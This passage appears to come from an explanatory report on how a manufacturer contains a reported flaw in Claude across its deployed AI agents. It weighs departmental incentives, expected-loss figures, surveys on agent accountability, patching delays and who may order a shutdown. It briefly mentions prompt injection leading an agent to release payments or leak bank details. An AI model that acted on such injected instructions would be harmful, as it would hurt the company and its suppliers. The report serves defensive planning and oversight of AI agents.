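Support worries about queues. Suppose customers send 4,000 messages a day, the help-desk product normally answers most of them, and staff can answer only 1,200. Switching the product off would add 2,800 messages to the queue every day. Support could manage without automatic refunds for much longer than without the product.

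Engineering can keep working without its coding assistant, though more slowly. Freezing the deployment pipeline would be far worse, because it would also delay security fixes, perhaps including one for this flaw.

Procurement holds the contract, so it has to get answers from the supplier without damaging a relationship the company will need next year. The contract may not help. *Behind the Curtain* (2025), an interview study of web-hosting providers, found that they often refused to fix reported flaws because they considered them outside their contractual responsibility. The help-desk supplier might take the same view of a flaw in Claude.

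Legal may have a deadline, because EU data protection law gives a company 72 hours to notify the regulator of a personal data breach. Rework's *AI Incident Response Playbook* points out that the 72 hours start when the company becomes aware of the breach, not when it finishes investigating. The search may uncover a breach, even though a flaw isn't one in itself. The lawyers also want to preserve evidence, so they may object if engineers delete an agent before anyone has copied its logs. In countries where legal privilege keeps some communications with lawyers out of court, they may want to direct the investigation themselves and limit who sees its findings.

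### What departments leave off the list

Little research seems to exist on how departments respond when asked to list their AI uses, but each department's interests suggest what it might leave out.

| Department | Likely to report | Likely to leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Security | Other departments' agents | Its own isolation tool, if it considers the details too sensitive |
| Finance | An agent that "matches invoices" | That the agent also releases payments |
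| Support | The help-desk product | The model inside it, which support may not know |
| Engineering | The approved coding assistant | Private subscriptions and old experiments whose keys still work |
| Procurement | Suppliers under contract | Agents that its own buyers have built |
| Legal | Contract review in Word | The outside law firm's use, and anything the lawyers consider privileged |

People can make most of these omissions without lying. A finance manager who thinks of the agent as an invoice matcher will describe it that way, especially if she expects security to switch off anything that sounds dangerous. A department may also exaggerate the harm a shutdown would do. Some Defense Department staff who wanted to keep Claude simply worked slowly. The manufacturer would probably get better answers by asking what each agent can change, and what would happen if it lost that ability but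 kept running.

The security department can't fill the gaps from its own knowledge. The password-software company 1Password surveyed 1,000 US employees, half of them IT and security staff and half developers (Atwell, 2026, *1Password's research finds AI agent adoption is outpacing governance*). Among the developers, 67% reported gaps in how their company managed agents, compared with 57% of the IT and security staff. A third of the IT and security staff had no idea how many agents and other non-human accounts their company used.

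### When security cannot explain why

Security may have received the flaw report on condition that it keeps the details confidential. Such conditions make sense because attackers can act quickly once a flaw is public. *To Patch or Not to Patch* (Nurse, 2025), a review of research on software updates, cites a finding that attackers exploit a quarter of high-risk flaws on the day of publication. The review also gives the argument that publicity pushes suppliers to release fixes sooner, though Nurse warns that the studies behind this are old.

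Confidentiality makes the internal argument harder to settle. If security can say only that Claude has a serious problem, finance has to give up its agent without being able to judge the danger. Finance may reasonably suspect that security is being overcautious, and security can't show otherwise.

Security can still describe the exposure without describing the flaw. It could ask departments to list every agent that reads text from outsiders and can make payments. This reveals little, because prompt injection is public knowledge, although an urgent request on a Saturday would make people wonder what had prompted it. If the conditions allow it, security could also brief one senior person in each department.

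### When finance and the company reach different answers

Suppose that stopping the finance agent costs €40,000 a day in overtime, late fees and lost discounts, all of which finance pays. For each day the agent keeps running, there is a 0.5% chance that someone exploits the flaw. An attack would cost finance €5 million in stolen payments and the rest of the company €10 million. (All of these figures are invented.)

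Finance's expected loss from keeping the agent is 0.5% of €5 million, or €25,000 a day. This is less than the €40,000 cost of stopping it, so finance keeps the agent. For the whole company, the expected loss is 0.5% of €15 million, or €75,000 a day, so the company should stop it. Both calculations are correct, but finance's leaves out the losses other departments would bear.

Finance and the company disagree when the daily chance of an attack is between about 0.27%, above which the company should stop the agent, and 0.8%, above which Finance would stop it on its own. Nobody can estimate the chance that precisely on the first morning, so a department can easily find an estimate that supports what it already wants.

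Security has the opposite incentive. It pays none of the €40,000 but would probably get much of the blame for an attack. It might therefore want to stop the agent even if the daily chance of an attack were 0.01%, which would make the company's expected loss only €1,500 a day.

If the manufacturer removes only the payment permission, the agent keeps matching invoices and clerks release the payments, which costs finance €10,000 a day. An attacker can no longer steal money through the agent but might still get it to reveal suppliers' bank details, which would cost the rest of the company €1 million.

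| Choice | Finance's expected daily cost | The company's expected daily cost |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the agent as it is | €25,000 | €75,000 |
| Stop the agent | €40,000 | €40,000 |
| Remove only the payment permission | €10,000 | €15,000 |

Finance and the company now prefer the same option, but this depends on what the agent can still do without the payment permission. If its access to data could still lead to a loss of €8 million, the company would face an expected cost of €50,000 a day even after removing the permission, and the company should stop the agent after all. Much of the risk of theft would also remain if clerks approved whatever the agent had matched.

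Many organisations may not be able to limit an agent's access so narrowly at short notice. In the Cloud Security Alliance survey, only 33% reported removing or changing access policies in real time to limit an agent, according to Baron. More reported disabling the agent's identity (49%) or shutting down the computing environment it runs in (42%). Either of these would cause about as much loss as stopping the finance agent.

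### Who answers for an agent

Two surveys covered who takes responsibility when an agent does something wrong. The Cloud Security Alliance ran one in January 2026, with 228 IT and security professionals. Aembit, which sells identity software for agents, paid for that survey and helped write the questions.

Of these respondents, 28% said responsibility fell on security or IT, 25% on development or engineering, and 18% on business or product owners. Another 9% said several teams shared it, 6% named the person who had started the agent, and 15% weren't sure. Even with a random sample of this size, the margin of error would be about 6.5 percentage points, so the difference between the top two answers could be due to chance.

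1Password's respondents, who worked at firms with at least 250 employees, gave different answers. Atwell reports that 24% named the leaders of the team or department, 19% the person using the agent, 17% the company's leadership and 13% the security team. Another 5% said their company held the agent itself accountable. Jason Meller, a 1Password executive, told Help Net Security that he saw this as a sign that those companies hadn't discussed the question, since nobody can fire or sue an agent (*Your AI agents can reach data no one approved*).

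Companies can give different answers and still each know who is responsible. One may have a clear rule that finance answers for its agents, and another may have a clear rule that security does. In the Cloud Security Alliance survey, only 9% said that nobody clearly owned decisions about how agents get access, though the headline of Help Net Security's *Who owns AI agent access?* says that at most companies "nobody knows".

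1Password's second question gives better evidence of a problem. When asked who should be accountable, 65% of all respondents chose someone other than whoever was accountable at their company. Their companies may have a rule, but most respondents disagree with it and so may be slow to follow it in an emergency.

Being responsible for an agent is also different from having the authority to stop it. A company may blame engineering for an agent's mistake but let only security shut the agent down. Neither survey reports who can order a shutdown.

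Other departments may have a say in disabling an agent, depending on the identity it runs under. The Cloud Security Alliance survey also found that 52% of organisations ran agents under an application's identity and 36% gave agents their own accounts. Many organisations use several kinds of identity. If an agent has its own account, its owner can agree to disable that account without consulting anyone. Disabling a shared account may stop another department's programs, so that department will want a say.

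### Why known software flaws stay unfixed

Research on ordinary software shows how much delay this kind of coordination can cause. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, keeps a catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to exploit. According to CyberScoop, Verizon examined more than 13,000 organisations and found they had fully fixed only 26% of these flaws in 2025, down from 38% the year before. The median time to a full fix rose from 32 days to 43. At the invented rate of 0.5% a day, the finance agent would have about a 19% chance of being attacked within 43 days.

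Some of this delay comes from the number of flaws. Qualys, which sells software for managing such flaws, gave Verizon more than a billion remediation records. Abbasi (2026), in *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR*, says defenders are working harder than ever and still falling behind.

In *Why, How and Where of Delays in Software Security Patch Management* (2022), Dissanayake, Zahedi and colleagues studied the causes of patching delays at an Australian health agency and the company that updated its servers. They read more than four years of meeting records and observed 66 meetings. Of 232 completed tasks, 132 had overrun the agency's time limits.

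The researchers counted 417 reasons for these delays, about three per task. Poor coordination was the most common, at 24.9%, followed by late information from other teams or suppliers, at 16.8%. These percentages are shares of all the reasons, so if coordination was counted no more than once per task, it played a part in about 104 of the 132 delays.

One task, upgrading old web browsers on some servers, should have taken a week but took 11 months. At one point it was waiting for a team to approve a price quote and for a list of the affected servers. The manufacturer could easily be delayed for the same two reasons, with finance yet to agree and nobody sure which deployments use Claude.

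Teams also delayed updates because hospitals didn't want their systems to go down. *A Grounded Theory of the Role of Coordination in Software Security Patch Management* (Dissanayake and Jayatilaka, 2021), an earlier study of the same organisations, reports that some critical emergency services ran on old systems. Staff often felt forced to postpone updates because the alternatives might have interrupted those services.

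Such caution can be reasonable. Nurse recalls the defective CrowdStrike update of 2024, which crashed computers around the world, and notes that attackers never exploit most registered flaws. Waiting is harder to defend for the flaws in CISA's catalogue, because attackers already use them.

These studies are only a rough guide to AI restrictions. An update usually interrupts a service for a few hours, while a restriction hampers work every day until a fix arrives, so departments may resist it more. But the manufacturer can remove a payment permission without waiting for a supplier or testing new code. The detailed evidence also comes from only one pair of organisations in one sector.

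Organisations can act faster when someone has the authority to insist. On 17 December 2021, CISA ordered US federal agencies to find Log4j and fix it by 23 December. Nurse found little data on how well such orders work.

### Who may order a shutdown

The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), a project of the standards body OASIS, has published one of the more specific answers in its *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025). In the framework's example table of incident roles, an incident commander is accountable for the decision to take a model offline and consults legal, an AI engineer carries it out, and the communications team is kept informed.

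The table has no column for the department that uses the model. If the manufacturer copied it unchanged, the commander could stop the finance agent without asking finance. This would be quick, but the commander might not know that a large payment run was due that afternoon. CoSAI tells organisations to adapt the table. A sensible change would be to consult the agent's owner within a fixed time, perhaps 30 minutes. The framework also lists milder measures, such as disabling an agent's tools or returning to an earlier model.

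Microsoft also recommends putting one person in command, who doesn't have to be the person with the most technical expertise. Brennen (2026), *AI Incident Response Guidebook*, a slide deck on the website of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, recommends that organisations decide beforehand who will make decisions in an incident. Brennen, who works for the technology investor In-Q-Tel, also wants every AI system to have a short-term containment plan before anyone deploys it, because finding the cause of a failure can take weeks.

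Such a plan for the finance agent could fit on one page. It would name the person who removes the agent's payment role, the clerks who take over, and the payments they should release first. Finance would have agreed to it months earlier, before anyone was arguing about a particular flaw.

None of this guidance includes a test of whether it speeds up decisions, but it does identify a plausible cause of delay. CoSAI says that when an attack involves several companies, the response often stalls because no one has clear authority over containment. It proposes dividing responsibility between the model's developer, the platform provider and others. This could help the manufacturer in a dispute with its help-desk supplier, but it wouldn't settle a dispute between finance and security.

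### Should the business owner or security decide?

Raghu Nandakumara of Illumio told Help Net Security that the business leader who approved an agent should own the outcome. He thinks making the security team the default owner of business decisions is a mistake, although this happens when a company hasn't named anyone else. He also says the UK's senior managers regime and the Australian financial regulator APRA both expect a named person to be accountable for AI outcomes.

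The owner usually knows most about what would be lost by stopping. The finance director, for example, knows which suppliers will halt deliveries if they don't get paid on Friday, and security probably doesn't.

But in the calculation above, the finance director would keep the agent because two-thirds of the loss would fall on others. She may also not be allowed to see the flaw report. And if she has to approve every restriction herself, an attacker may have several extra hours whenever she is on a plane.

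Giving the decision to security avoids these delays but creates other problems. Security doesn't have to deal with the queues and late payments it causes, so it may restrict too much. It would also have a conflict of interest when the flawed model runs its own isolation tool.

Meller proposes instead that whoever authorised an agent's access should answer for what it does. This rule works well for the finance agent, because someone must have approved its payment role, but badly for the help-desk product, whose integration account was created before the product had any AI. The rule also suits 1Password, which is building a product that ties each credential to the person who authorised it.

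These positions conflict less than they seem, because even Nandakumara makes security responsible for how quickly the company can stop an agent. Security could be allowed to remove a permission immediately for, say, 24 hours. After that, an executive whose budget covers both kinds of loss, such as the chief operating officer, would decide whether to extend the restriction. Finance would estimate the cost of stopping the agent, and security would estimate the chance of an attack. For security's own tool, the executive should decide from the start.

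### Should the company finish the inventory first?

The case for a complete inventory is that a company can't choose sensible restrictions without one. Under CoSAI's framework, organisations should list every model in production, with its owner, data, risks and importance. Japan's AI Safety Institute warns that an organisation that doesn't grasp the scope of an incident could suspend an entire system unnecessarily.

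If the manufacturer doesn't know which of its 60 deployments are the most dangerous, it could realistically block them all. If the 54 less dangerous ones each save €2,000 a day in staff time, blocking them costs €108,000 a day and may prevent very little harm.

The opposing view is that the inventory takes too long. Microsoft advises containing an incident before investigating it. Nandakumara adds that companies often plan to restrict an agent once they understand it better, but they rarely reach that point.

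Leaving the finance agent untouched until the inventory is finished also has an expected cost, about €750,000 if the inventory takes ten days. Removing the agent's payment permission on the first day would reduce this to about €150,000. The manufacturer already knows about this agent, so finishing the inventory wouldn't change the decision.

Much of the dispute is about timing. CoSAI puts the inventory under preparation, before an incident, while Microsoft's advice is for an incident already under way. A company that has no good list when an incident begins should restrict the powerful agents it knows about and keep searching for others, because restricting the finance agent does not limit a buyer's agent that nobody has recorded.
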